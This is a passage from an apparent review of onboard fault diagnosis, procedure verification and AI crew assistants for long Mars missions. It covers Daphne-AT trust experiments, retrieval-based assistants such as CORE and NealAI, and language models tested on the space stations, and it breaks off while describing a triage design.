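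Many faults do not progress steadily. A leak can widen, and a battery can seem fine until it overheats. The estimated time until harm also depends on the diagnosis. If the cause is probably a blocked filter that will take days to do harm, but there is a 10 percent chance of a short circuit that will start a fire in 20 minutes, averaging the two times would be misleading. The crew should first rule out the short circuit or cut the power. NASA therefore asked for a separate estimate, with its uncertainty, for each possible effect of a fault.

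A crew could wait for advice that arrives too late if the estimate is too long, or rush into a repair when Houston had time to help if it is too short.

### Writing a new procedure

Procedure synthesis creates a new procedure when no prepared one fits. A planner like Remote Agent's can search for a sequence of actions that leads from the vehicle's present condition to a safe one. NASA's request also allows language models to suggest steps if other software verifies them.

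Engineers cannot test every possible procedure before launch. With 20 available actions, there are 64 million sequences of six steps. Testing each one for a minute would take about 122 years.

The designers of Gateway's vehicle system manager reduced this problem by building complicated responses from simpler behaviours. *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* describes how they used the manager's planner this way to respond to an unexpected loss of contact with Earth. They could add the response as data when the schedule limited changes to the flight software. Engineers can test each behaviour separately, but behaviours that are safe alone can be dangerous in combination. For example, closing a valve and starting a pump may each be harmless, but running the pump against the closed valve could damage the pump.

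### Why new procedures are hard to check on board

The crew needs a new procedure because the vehicle is not behaving as its designers expected. Onboard software can check the steps only against a model of the vehicle, and that model may contain the same mistaken assumption that kept the designers from anticipating the fault. If the program that writes the procedure uses the same model, the check can miss errors that the model causes.

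On Earth, engineers can test a procedure in simulators, as they did for Apollo 14, or on duplicate hardware, and they can ask the people who built the equipment. A Mars crew would have few duplicates, and checking a procedure would use up some of the time left before the fault causes harm.

Simulation can still find many bad procedures. Monte Carlo simulation runs the same steps hundreds of times with small random changes in temperatures, timing and sensor errors. A procedure would have to succeed in all 299 of 299 runs to show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. At five minutes per run, that would take about 25 hours. The result would apply only if the simulation matched the damaged vehicle.

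NASA's list of possible methods also includes model checking beforehand and monitoring during operation, both of which Gateway's engineers planned to use on their software. Monitoring is more useful when the model is in doubt, because it compares each result with the expected one. The crew could begin with steps that are easy to reverse and stop at the first unexpected reading. This works poorly for a procedure with an irreversible step, such as venting a tank, so waiting for Earth would help most there, if there is time.

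### Certifying software that learns from examples

In March 2024, Carbone told a meeting of power engineers that NASA had no process for testing and verifying AI in flight software, and no safety standard for AI on crewed flights. In conventional assurance, engineers trace each written requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. A trained classifier's behaviour comes from its training examples, so no single line of code corresponds to a rule such as "report a leaking cable". Goodloe concluded in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that considerable basic research was still needed.

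One alternative is an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers break a main claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence. For the power detector, the main claim might be that a wrong diagnosis cannot cut off the crew's air. To support it, engineers could check the design to confirm that the detector can only give advice, and test whether the ordinary limit checks keep working if the detector fails. The argument would then depend less on the classifier being right. However, a convincing case can still leave out a hazard that nobody thought of.

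*Implementing an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Approach to Safety and Mission Success* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2024) describes a NASA standard under development that uses assurance cases for spaceflight in general. For autonomous systems, the *MCO Earth Independent Operations (EIO) Domain* summary describes CARMEL, a 20-month project led by Ames and due to end in 2026. The project is meant to produce a sample assurance case, a certification process and software tools, modelled on the practice of American regulators for aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Its example is a spacecraft near the Moon that navigates without help from Earth during normal operation, which is an easier problem than an unfamiliar fault on a Mars ship. The project is meant only to take the method from a proof of concept to laboratory testing.

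The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes common standards for Europe's space industry and has published a machine-learning handbook. According to the handbook (ECSS, 2024), learned software can respond intelligently to behaviour that was not in its training data, "as long as it is within the training domain". An unanticipated anomaly may well be outside that domain, and the software may then give a confident answer with no basis. A diagnostic tool for a crew therefore needs a reliable way to detect when an anomaly is outside its training domain.

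A draft of the handbook, ECSS (2023), includes a "safety cage", which separates acceptable states from warning and catastrophic ones. Carbone similarly recommended limiting an AI system to a small set of permitted actions, which leaves less to test. A cage protects well against known dangers, but the right action for a new fault may be one that the designers excluded, as when the Apollo 14 crew had to make their computer ignore its abort switch.

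Testing is even harder if the software keeps learning during the flight, because the crew would no longer be using the program that engineers certified. Freezing the model before launch would avoid this problem, but the model would slowly become less accurate as the equipment changed over three years. Engineers on Earth could retrain it with data from the ship and send back a new version, since retraining is rarely urgent. They would still have to show that the update was safe without being able to test it on the ship's ageing equipment.

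### Flight computers

Radiation in space can damage processors and change the data they hold. Flight computers are built to withstand it, but they are much slower than ordinary computers. The hybrid detector may not need much computing power, though. If its classifier had 200 decision trees, each using at most six comparisons, it would make at most 1,200 comparisons per check. Training takes far more computation, but engineers can do that on Earth.

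Other tools for diagnosing faults and planning repairs need more computing resources. A language model with 7 billion adjustable numbers needs about 14 gigabytes of memory if each number takes two bytes, and it uses nearly all of those numbers to produce each fragment of a word. Simulations that check a new procedure may have to finish before a fault causes harm.

NASA wants its fault-diagnosis tools to work with a new processor called High-Performance Spaceflight Computing. According to Mikaelian (2026), it has 100 times the performance per watt of older radiation-hardened chips. If the 299 simulations in the earlier example ran 100 times faster on the same power, they would take 15 minutes instead of 25 hours. A crew could then reject a bad procedure and check another within an hour, but the results could still be wrong if the model of the ship were wrong.

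## 2020 to 2026: experiments on whether crews understand and use the aids

An astronaut who gets a diagnosis from onboard software has to decide whether to believe it, sometimes without time to ask mission control. Daniel Selva's group at Texas A&M University has studied that decision using Daphne-AT, an assistant that detects faults in life-support equipment, ranks the possible causes and proposes procedures. The group has tested it with students and with crews in a NASA habitat, and has varied its accuracy.

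### How Daphne-AT ranks causes

Daphne-AT receives live readings, such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels in the air, and alerts the crew when one leaves its normal range. It then searches a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The graph has several hundred entries and links covering the parts of the life-support system, the anomalies that can affect each part, and the procedures that resolve each anomaly (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022, *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*).

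Each anomaly has a signature, the set of readings it would disturb. The software looks for anomalies whose signatures fit the abnormal readings, and later versions show the user how likely each one is. A simple formula illustrates how such a ranking can work, although Daphne-AT's own scoring may differ:

score = symptoms that match ÷ all symptoms in either the readings or the signature

Suppose the airflow is low and carbon dioxide is high. A clogged filter would cause exactly these two symptoms, so it scores 2/2. A failed fan would cause both but would also stop drawing current, which has not happened, so it scores 2/3. A worn-out carbon dioxide absorber would raise carbon dioxide but not affect the airflow, so it scores 1/2.

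The filter ranks first because it fits the readings best, but the formula doesn't account for how often filters clog. Like earlier diagnostic programs, Daphne-AT can also mistake a fault that isn't among its entries for one that is.

Different faults can produce the same sensor readings. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, give the example of a clogged filter and a faulty sensor. An astronaut could tell which it was by looking at the filter, but the first version of Daphne-AT could not use what the crew saw. The group therefore began work on a version that would request an inspection and use the result, as ESA's SCOPE had done.

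### Large gains in the laboratory

The group began with a pilot study of five people. According to Selva (2021), *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, the participants had two hours of training and then dealt with four anomalies with Daphne-AT and four without it. In such studies, half the participants normally start with the aid and half without, so that practice does not favour either condition. *Experimental Design & Pilot Testing for ECLSS Anomaly Resolution* reports preliminary results of better performance and lower workload with the aid.

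Twelve people with science or engineering backgrounds, averaging about 25 years old, took part in the main laboratory experiment. They worked in a virtual copy of NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a habitat at Johnson Space Center where crews live as if on a space mission. Each person faced five urgent life-support anomalies with Daphne-AT and five without it. Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, report these averages:

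| Measure | With Daphne-AT | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies correctly resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| Mental workload | 45.53 | 65.97 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness | 5.19 | 4.41 | 0.052 |

A p-value of 0.002 means that if the aid had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 2 of 1,000 such experiments. The gain was also large in practical terms, with performance rising from 54 to 82 percent of the anomalies. Participants worked faster with the aid.

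The evidence is weaker for situation awareness, or knowing what is happening and what may happen next. The p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, although Selva and colleagues wrote in the same month that all results so far showed significant improvements, including in situation awareness. The group's later journal paper found no significant change overall, according to Texas A&M Engineering, the university's news service. Participants also rated their own awareness in a questionnaire after each session, which measures how well they felt they understood the situation. An experimenter could measure their understanding directly by pausing the simulation and asking which valve was open or which reading would change next.

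Daphne-AT gave its users an alarm, a diagnosis and a procedure together, so the experiment could not show which of these helped. Much of the benefit may have come from finding the right procedure quickly. Daphne-AT's knowledge graph came largely from procedures used in HERA, and the experimenters designed the anomalies around HERA's equipment. The test therefore probably favoured the software, because the faults were close to those it already covered.

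### Little gain for trained crews

The group then tested Daphne-AT in HERA, starting with a mission in late 2021. Each of the four crew members dealt with six anomalies alone, three with the aid and three without. The crew then handled six more complex anomalies together, again using the aid for half. Other crews repeated the tests. The university's account mentions eight crews of four, but Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, reports four 45-day missions with 16 people in total.

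In HERA, Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how quickly people resolved anomalies. Selva attributed part of the difference from the laboratory results to training and experience. HERA's crews included engineers and pilots, they spent more time with the assistant, and the researchers had a limited number of anomalies to show them. People who have already practised resolving an anomaly may know which procedure to open without help.

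A small sample could also have hidden a benefit. An experiment that tests each of 16 people under both conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit only if the average benefit is at least about three-quarters of the typical variation in benefit from person to person. For the group sessions, the sample was effectively four crews.

Research on doctors fits Selva's explanation. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors were most accurate when the advice came from an AI and included marks on the image. Doctors who were not specialists in the task gained considerably from such advice when it was correct.

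Neither Daphne-AT experiment tested the case that matters most on a Mars mission, in which a highly trained crew faces a fault that nobody has practised. The students were inexperienced, and the HERA crews had practised. Such a fault would make the members of a Mars crew partly novices again. The aid might then help them as much as it helped the students, or its knowledge graph might not include the fault.

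Dutta and colleagues had planned for the crew to talk to Daphne-AT, but the speech recognition worked much worse in HERA than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. The software confused words such as "two", "to" and "too". The designers had also not provided a spoken word to start the assistant, which astronauts needed when their hands were inside a machine. The group dropped the speech interface for that series of missions. Selva discussed training, interface design and competition from printed emergency charts in a 2025 interview with TWiT, a podcast network.

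Josan also used a standard questionnaire to compare people's trust in Daphne-AT. The average score was 30.67 in the laboratory, 25.95 in HERA when people worked alone, and 30.60 in HERA when they worked as a crew. The difference between the laboratory and solo HERA scores is 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Even a clear difference would not show which group's trust better matched the software's reliability.

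HERA crews also tested scheduling software on the same missions. NASA researchers asked 16 people to plan a working day for their whole crew and gave half of them software aids for spotting conflicts and limits. Those with the aids finished 20 percent faster and broke 33 percent fewer scheduling rules, but the sample was too small for either difference to be statistically significant. Crews also regularly rescheduled their own work without being asked, and having the aids did not seem to affect how often they did so, according to preliminary results in slides by Jessica Marquez (2024) of NASA. Counting broken rules is useful because the result does not depend on how people feel about the software.

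### Explanations and inaccurate advice

An aid can explain a diagnosis, for example by listing the readings that support it. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (2025), Dutta, Josan and colleagues tested whether explanations help. They gave each of 30 people a version of the assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person used it in one session with explanations and another without.

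People performed better when the assistant explained its recommendations. They also reported more trust, better situation awareness and greater confidence in their answers. The assistant's accuracy affected their performance, workload and confidence but had no significant effect on their trust.

That last result is worrying, because people should trust an inaccurate assistant less, but the experiment was not well suited to detecting a difference in trust. Each person saw only one level of accuracy, so had nothing to compare it with. If the groups were equal in size, each had ten people, and comparing two of them would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations. The result is a reason to test whether users notice a poor aid, but it does not show that they fail to.

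In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) later varied how certain the diagnosis was. They compared basic explanations, which described in words how likely each cause was, with advanced ones, which gave numbers and detailed justifications. Results were significantly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the advanced explanations were particularly effective at improving performance in those cases.

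This is good evidence for showing a crew more than the leading cause when the diagnosis is uncertain. But if an aid rates the wrong cause at 95 percent, the crew gets no warning to check further, and a detailed justification could make the mistake more persuasive.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and loss of skill

Over-reliance means accepting advice that should be rejected. Astronauts using the Station's water analyser may have over-relied on its software when they followed its mistaken recommendations. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring good advice. Atf and Lewis describe one cause, the "cry-wolf effect", in which users who have had many false alarms stop responding and miss a real one. More trust is an improvement only if the aid is reliable enough to justify it. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues argue that trust should be appropriate, because the wrong amount can lead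 people to misuse an AI system or stop using it.

Loss of skill takes longer to develop. An astronaut who lets software diagnose every fault gets little practice at diagnosing them, and over three years may lose the ability to manage without the software or to recognise its mistakes, which makes over-reliance more likely.

A study needs several features to detect these problems:

1. Some of the advice must be wrong, including some that the aid presents with high confidence, and participants must not know which.
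2. Participants should record their own diagnosis before they see the aid's, so that the researchers can tell whether the advice corrected a mistake or caused one.
3. The researchers should report results separately for right and wrong advice.
4. To measure loss of skill, participants must work without the aid at the beginning and again after months of using it, alongside a similar group that practised without it.

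The X-ray study shows why the first feature matters. The doctors received only correct advice, so accepting all of it was the best strategy, and the study could not distinguish over-reliance from good judgement. Dutta and colleagues' 2025 experiment came closer to what is needed because it varied the assistant's accuracy. But its overall results still combine two effects, since explanations could help people accept right answers and also lead them to accept wrong ones.

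The invented figures in this table show how an average can hide the problem. The aid is right in 80 of 100 cases and wrong in the other 20.

| Condition | Correct answers when the aid is right | Correct answers when the aid is wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

Explanations improve the total by ten, but people catch only 4 of the aid's 20 mistakes instead of 10. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake can do, so it might be acceptable for a science instrument but not for the air supply.

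Measuring how well people catch an aid's mistakes takes many trials. If 12 people each received one piece of wrong advice and all of them rejected it, researchers could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 22 percent of similar people would accept it. Giving each person more wrong advice would improve the statistics but make the test less realistic, because participants would soon become suspicious. A reliable aid on a real ship might be right for months before its first serious mistake, when the crew would be least prepared to question it.

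### Explanations that help people catch errors

An astronaut can find an explanation satisfying even if it doesn't help them catch an error. "The filter is clogged because airflow is low" sounds reasonable, but a faulty sensor could also give a low airflow reading. "If the filter is clogged, the pressure on its two sides should differ" could be more useful, because the astronaut can check the pressure difference independently of the diagnosis to help confirm it.

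Medical experiments give reason for caution about AI explanations in general. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) tested several levels of explanation with 28 clinicians who worked on breast cancer. More explanation did not always improve their trust or diagnoses. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. People relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view.

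These results seem to conflict with the finding by Selva's group that explanations improved performance, but the tasks and users differ. A specialist looking at a medical image can see the evidence directly and may gain little from an explanation, while a student facing an unfamiliar life-support system may need one to know which readings are relevant. An astronaut could be in either position, depending on the fault.

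The *Nature Medicine* results suggest that users should commit to a first diagnosis before the software shows its own. This would also give a spacecraft crew some of the practice they need to keep their skills. Because it would take time, it is better suited to faults that will do harm in several hours than to those that leave only minutes. For the most urgent faults, the crew could follow the aid's advice on making the equipment safe, then form their own view before starting a repair.

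Developers sometimes call a system explainable because users can trace its advice to a source. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a spacewalk aid of this kind. Its developers tested it by reconstructing Apollo 14's spacewalks. They also gave AI models more than 600 test tasks. The models retrieved procedures well but were much worse at planning several steps and dealing with the unexpected. Such tests reveal where the software makes mistakes, but finding out whether a crew notices them would require an experiment with people.

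### What crews ask for

*Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight* (Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson, 2025) reports half-hour interviews about voice assistants with three active astronauts and 12 engineers, instructors and scientists. The astronauts had spent about 900 days in space between them, and several interviewees had worked with CIMON, the conversational robot on the Station.

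They wanted an assistant that would adapt to the task and the person, work without a connection to Earth, and communicate through more than speech. They doubted its reliability most. One engineer recalled that every system he had tried had worked poorly, and another insisted that equipment in space must work "ten times out of ten". An instructor wanted to keep AI in a supporting role, away from spacewalks, until its responses were reliable. Another saw no reason for a Station crew to ask an AI when they could talk to a colleague on the ground whom they knew and had trained with, an objection that is much weaker at Mars, where signal delay prevents live conversation with Earth.

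Some people liked the idea of an assistant that responded to their mood, but most preferred one with a neutral personality, especially in an emergency. Several found imitation of human feelings unsettling. One astronaut wanted to control the information shown in a spacesuit's visor without having to ask Mission Control. An instructor suggested that software could learn which step of a procedure an astronaut found difficult and show the astronaut a video of themselves doing it correctly in training.

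The researchers chose these people for their expertise and found them through professional contacts. This is a sensible way to discover what designers may have overlooked, but it cannot show how common each view is among astronauts. By the 13th interview, no new themes were appearing, which suggests the researchers had heard this group's main concerns.

Anderson's (2026) doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, includes a survey that asked about authority more directly. Of the 123 people in its target group, 25 replied, most of whom had experience as astronauts or on simulated missions. None favoured fully autonomous decisions by AI. They consistently preferred an assistant under human supervision, and they considered an always-available override essential, a slightly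 stricter position than NASA's human-rating rules take.

The respondents had moderate trust in AI. They wanted near-perfect reliability as the stakes rose, and would accept more risk in scientific experiments than in life support or navigation. They also valued explanations highly.

With only 25 replies from 123 people, these results are imprecise. Even in a random sample of that size, an answer given by half of the respondents would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. If 12 of the 123 favoured full autonomy, a random sample of 25 would still miss all of them about 6 percent of the time. The sample was also not random, because people chose whether to reply. Those with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to answer, and the other 98 could hold different views.

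Stated preferences may also differ from behavior. Someone who insists on an override in a questionnaire may still follow a convincing recommendation when tired and short of time. All 25 respondents wanted to help develop and train the AI systems they would use. Their involvement would let researchers watch astronauts work with an aid that sometimes fails, and would let the astronauts learn what kinds of mistakes it makes before they depended on it.

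## 2018 to 2026: conversational assistants, from CIMON to language models

The first conversational assistant to work with astronauts in orbit was CIMON (Crew Interactive Mobile Companion), a free-flying ball with a screen for a face. ESA's Alexander Gerst tried it on the Station in November 2018. CIMON could give only the answers its developers had prepared. Most newer assistants use language models, which compose an answer by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. They can answer questions nobody foresaw, but can also give false answers that sound correct.

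### CIMON and its link to Earth

CIMON used Watson, IBM's question-answering software. *AI Assistants for Spaceflight Procedures* (Bensch, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) describes it as rule-based, because it could respond only to a fixed set of questions about procedures. Amazon's Alexa, which flew around the Moon on the uncrewed Artemis I mission in 2022, had the same limitation. CIMON-2, which reached the Station in December 2019, could also recognise images and analyse emotions, but it needed an internet connection. Near Mars, the signal's round trip would delay an answer from a computer on Earth by 6 to 44 minutes.

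The first tests of CIMON-2 focused mainly on movement and speech. CIMON-2 followed spoken commands to fly to a particular place in the Columbus laboratory, wherever it started from, according to I-Connect007's *CIMON-2 Makes Its Successful Debut on the ISS*.

In July 2025, the Japanese astronaut Takuya Onishi used CIMON to direct Int-Ball2, a flying robot camera in another module. ActuIA's *Mission ICHIBAN* explains that IBM's watsonx software translated his spoken instructions into commands for the camera. Int-Ball2 then searched for hidden objects, including a Rubik's Cube and a hammer, and sent live pictures to CIMON's screen.

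Astronauts spend about a tenth of their working time taking photographs, according to IBM's *German Japanese Space Agencies Achieve Robotics Milestone Aboard International Space Station*, so a voice-controlled camera could be useful. However, IBM's stated objectives were to get the robots working together across separate networks and to interest the public. NASA's *JAXA astronaut Takuya Onishi sets up the CIMON AI-powered robotic assistant* (2025) mentions relief from less important work only as a potential benefit. The flights showed that a crew could get a robot to carry out simple tasks by talking to it, but they did not show that this saved the crew time.

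### Answering from trusted documents

A language model on its own answers from patterns in its training text. *Towards a Reliable Offline Personal AI Assistant for Long Duration Spaceflight* (Bensch, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an astronaut on a spacewalk who asks how to fix a component. If the training text lacks the latest procedure, the model might recommend an unsuitable tool as confidently as it would the right one. Further training on spaceflight documents makes this less likely, but the astronaut still cannot see where an answer came from.

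Retrieval-augmented generation reduces the problem by having the model answer from passages that other software first fetches from a trusted document store. CORE (Checklist Organizer for Research and Exploration), a prototype by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), ESA and the University of Washington, works this way. Its developers loaded ten published Station procedures and asked for the fourth step in reviving a person who is not breathing. The method has five steps:

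1. Before anyone asks a question, software divides the documents into passages. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When the astronaut speaks, speech recognition turns the question into text, and the software makes an embedding of the question.
3. A search finds the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.
4. The software sends the model the question and these passages together. CORE's instructions also tell the model to repeat the procedure step word for word, and to say so if the information is missing.
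5. The model writes an answer, which the display can link to its source.

A common measure of similarity between two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had only two. If the question's embedding is (3, 4) and the resuscitation step's is (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. A passage about cleaning air filters, with the embedding (5, 0), would score 0.60, so the search would fetch the resuscitation step first.

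CORE returned the correct step, which was to attach the defibrillator's electrodes to the patient's chest. It also retrieved the picture showing where to place them, which the step's text does not specify. It could find the picture because the developers had stored the procedures in a knowledge graph that linked each procedure to its images and revision date.

A search can give the wrong passage a high similarity score. Bensch and colleagues note that embeddings often represent numbers poorly, so passages with different dates or temperatures can receive almost the same score. The same could happen with instructions for two versions of a pump. Errors can also occur at other steps, and a link to the source reveals only some of them.

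| Where the error enters | Example | What the crew finds by opening the source |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | The procedure predates the equipment now on board | An old date, but perhaps no sign of what has changed |
| Search | The search fetches instructions for a similar device | The wrong device name |
| Division into passages | The passage leaves out a warning from the previous page | The warning, if the link opens the whole procedure |
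| Answer | The model writes "valve 2" where the procedure has "valve 3" | The correct valve |
| Condition of the vehicle | A second fault makes the correct procedure dangerous | Nothing wrong |

An astronaut who has to read the whole procedure to confirm one step saves only the time needed to find the procedure. Because CORE is supposed to repeat steps exactly, ordinary software could compare its answer with the original and flag any difference, such as a wrong valve number. But neither the astronaut nor the software could confirm from the documents that a procedure suited an unanticipated anomaly.

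CORE's developers reported correct answers in their first tests but did not say how many questions they asked. The version they tested used GPT-4, a 2023 model available only online. They planned a user study at ESA's astronaut centre to test an offline version that would display instructions over the astronaut's view of the equipment.

### From answering questions to operating equipment

METIS (Mars Exploration Telemetry-Driven Information System), another DLR project, is intended to perform all of the ground's current activities on board, with little work for the crew during routine operations. It consists of four programs, called agents. The first monitors telemetry, and the second looks for similar past cases to decide how to respond to an anomaly. The third changes the mission timeline accordingly, and the fourth carries out the new plan. The developers have tested some of the components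 with real data from Columbus.

These agents do not need a language model, but Bensch and colleagues proposed adding one in their 2024 paper on offline assistants. The crew could then ask questions about manuals, images and live telemetry, and could review or edit the agents' decisions in ordinary language. They also thought this review could become increasingly automated, which would give the software more autonomy from the crew as well as from Earth.

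If METIS finds no suitable past case, it refers the problem to controllers on Earth. This works for problems that develop slowly, but it leaves a Mars crew without an answer to many urgent, unanticipated anomalies. A store of past cases might have helped on Apollo 12, but it would have been less useful on Apollo 14, when engineers had to invent a way around a faulty switch.

The French space agency, CNES, lets its assistant control equipment in a simulated Moon or Mars base. *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (Baron, Marche and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the system, now called AMAIA, handles requests. A small classifier recognises common commands, such as turning on a light, and acts on them in about 0.2 seconds. It passes anything it cannot confidently recognise to a language model, which chooses a software tool, reads the result and then either uses another tool or answers.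 The language model route takes about 5 to 12 seconds.

The division helps with safety as well as speed, because engineers can test a fixed list of commands far more thoroughly than the sequences of actions a language model might put together. The model has tools to search documents and earlier conversations, switch devices on and off, schedule actions, read data from the crew's smartwatches and drive a rover with a robotic arm.

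Spoken rover commands, including "Scout, stop", can take up to 5 seconds to work. A rover moving at half a metre a second could travel 2.5 metres in that time, so a nearby astronaut would need a separate stop button. Baron and colleagues also list "Turn off the water pump" as an example command, but they do not describe requiring crew approval for risky actions. Without that step, a speech-recognition error could turn off equipment by mistake.

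Six people used AMAIA's text chat during a month-long simulated mission at the Mars Desert Research Station. They could contact outside support only during a short daily period, but AMAIA remained available because it ran on local computers. The crew liked its clarity and speed, but its speech recognition had some problems, as Daphne-AT's had in NASA's habitat. Baron and colleagues measured response times but left for later how often AMAIA understood a request, gave a correct answer or completed a task, so the trial provides little evidence of whether a crew should trust AMAIA.

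### The Surface Avatar assistant

The most detailed test results for a European assistant come from Surface Avatar, an experiment in which astronauts on the Station controlled robots in a simulated Martian landscape in Germany. In the final session, in July 2025, NASA's Jonny Kim commanded a humanoid, a rover and two four-legged robots, according to DLR (2025). In *NealAI*, Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues describe a chat assistant that answered questions about the robots, the control screen and the day's goals. The astronaut used it from orbit, but the model ran on computers beside the robots.

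A manual could not answer every question because the actions available to the robots changed as they worked. For example, the humanoid could pick up a sample container only after it had located the container station and moved there. NealAI first sorted each question into one of five categories and fetched the relevant information. If the astronaut asked about an action the humanoid could not yet take, an ordinary planning program calculated the missing steps, and the language model explained them. NealAI could not command the robots.

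The developers tested the system on simulations of the robots. It chose the right category for 84 percent of questions that were not about specific robot actions. For questions about actions, it chose the right category 74 percent of the time and then matched the question to the right action in 78 percent of those cases, for an overall success rate of about 58 percent on action questions.

Giving the model more information helped with some questions and hurt with others. When the developers removed the details about the selected robot and its available actions from the sorting step, accuracy rose from 71 to 90 percent on questions about manual remote control but fell from 74 to 48 percent on questions about robot actions. The extra details had made the model more likely to treat any question as one about a robot action.

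One of the developers then judged 387 complete answers without seeing which information the assistant had fetched, and rated 76 percent correct, meaning that they contained relevant facts and nothing invented. About 86 percent were correct when NealAI had chosen the right category, compared with 43 percent when it had chosen the wrong one. By these figures, nearly half of the incorrect answers came after NealAI had chosen the right category. Choosing the right category every time would reduce errors, but about one answer in seven would still be wrong.

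If each answer independently has a 76 percent chance of being correct, the chance that ten answers are all correct is 0.76^10, or about 6 percent. An astronaut could tolerate that error rate when asking about a robot on a practice site, but not when following ten instructions for a life-support repair.

In the live session, NealAI correctly answered five questions that the developers had chosen in advance. The astronaut then asked his own questions. NealAI correctly identified the two robots that resemble dogs, but it named one of them as the fastest without any information about their speeds. It later correctly replied that it did not have that robot's speed. It also misclassified a question about realigning graphics on the control screen and invented an answer. It rejected a follow-up question as off-topic because it had no access to the earlier conversation.

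The astronaut rated the assistant's knowledge of the mission 3 out of 6 and its helpfulness between 3 and 5, depending on the subject. One person's ratings are weak evidence of how other astronauts would respond, but the session revealed problems that the prepared questions had missed.

Knestel and colleagues chose a small model, with 24 billion adjustable numbers, because a spacecraft would have limited computing power. They planned to test a larger one. The largest openly available model at the time had about 42 times as many adjustable numbers and would need about 500 gigabytes of memory, even at half a byte for each number. Open models have improved a lot since then, so a newer model the same size as the one they tested might do better, but only repeating the tests would show by how much.

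### Language models on the stations

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American technology contractor, announced in August 2024 that it was running a language model on the International Space Station. Consulting Magazine's *Booz Allen Deploys Generative AI in Space* (2024) reports that the model was believed to be the first in space, and that helping astronauts was a future aim. The model ran on a computer built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise and could search instruction manuals. Booz Allen's *Deploying a Large Language Model in Space* explains that it used an inverted index, which lists where each word appears, like the index of a book. This avoided the power needed to search a database of embeddings.

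A second model, Space Llama, followed in April 2025. Booz Allen and Meta adapted it from Meta's Llama 3.2 to replace paper documents on the Station and reduce the need for instructions from the ground, according to Via Satellite's *Booz Allen and Meta Tailor Llama AI Model for the ISS* (2025). Reim, in *Booz Allen, Meta Test ‘Space Llama’ AI System On Space Station*, reports that it was "fully functional" in a test on 24 April.

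Booz Allen claims that Space Llama's safeguards guarantee it "will never hallucinate", meaning that it will never invent information. The company gives no number of test questions or error rate to support this claim, and even a long run of correct answers could not prove it. Booz Allen describes how astronauts will use the system for repairs and anomalies, but reports no case of an astronaut doing so.

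Astronauts on China's Tiangong station have used a language model, Wukong AI, for their work. It arrived on a cargo ship in July 2025 with a knowledge base about spaceflight standards. The day before a spacewalk in August, Chen Dong and Wang Jie asked it for the work schedule, and it replied with guidance and links. China Daily's *Space station crew gains AI assistant* (2025) quotes Wang praising the content and a staff member at China's astronaut centre saying the crew had given positive feedback. This state-media account reports no errors and gives no measurements. The system also has a second model on the ground for in-depth analysis, and a crew near Mars would have to wait for its answers.

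Russian cosmonauts on the International Space Station used a large language model that ran without ground servers during an expedition that ended in July 2026. Sergei Kud-Sverchkov told TASS, the Russian news agency, that the crew used it to log communication sessions and prepare messages and reports for Earth. He called this the first use of a large language model by crew members aboard the Station. Sergei Krikalev, who oversees human spaceflight at the Russian space agency Roscosmos, told TASS that it was a test programme, closer to a scientific experiment.

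According to TASS's account of Kud-Sverchkov's remarks, the developers had adapted the model to noise, technical terms and a mixture of Russian and English. After he returned to Earth, however, he told Sputnik's Chinese service that they still needed to do this and that the system was not yet a real assistant. Sputnik's *Use of AI at International Space Station to Be Expanded* (2026), which identifies the model as GigaChat, reports that Roscosmos nevertheless plans to give it more tasks.

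The reported uses in orbit were looking up information and preparing records. An astronaut can usually check a schedule or correct a report before a mistake does harm. These uses provide little evidence about how well a model could help diagnose a failing vehicle.

### A model that coordinates but does not decide

The triage design published by Lopez-Francos and colleagues in October 2026 is for that harder task. Triage here means gathering evidence and choosing an early response while the cause is still uncertain. Their main example is the false ammonia alarm of 2015, which they move to a Mars ship. They limit the language model's authority by giving much of the work to other programs:

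- The language model talks to the crew and coordinates the other programs. It chooses from a fixed list of ways to gather information.
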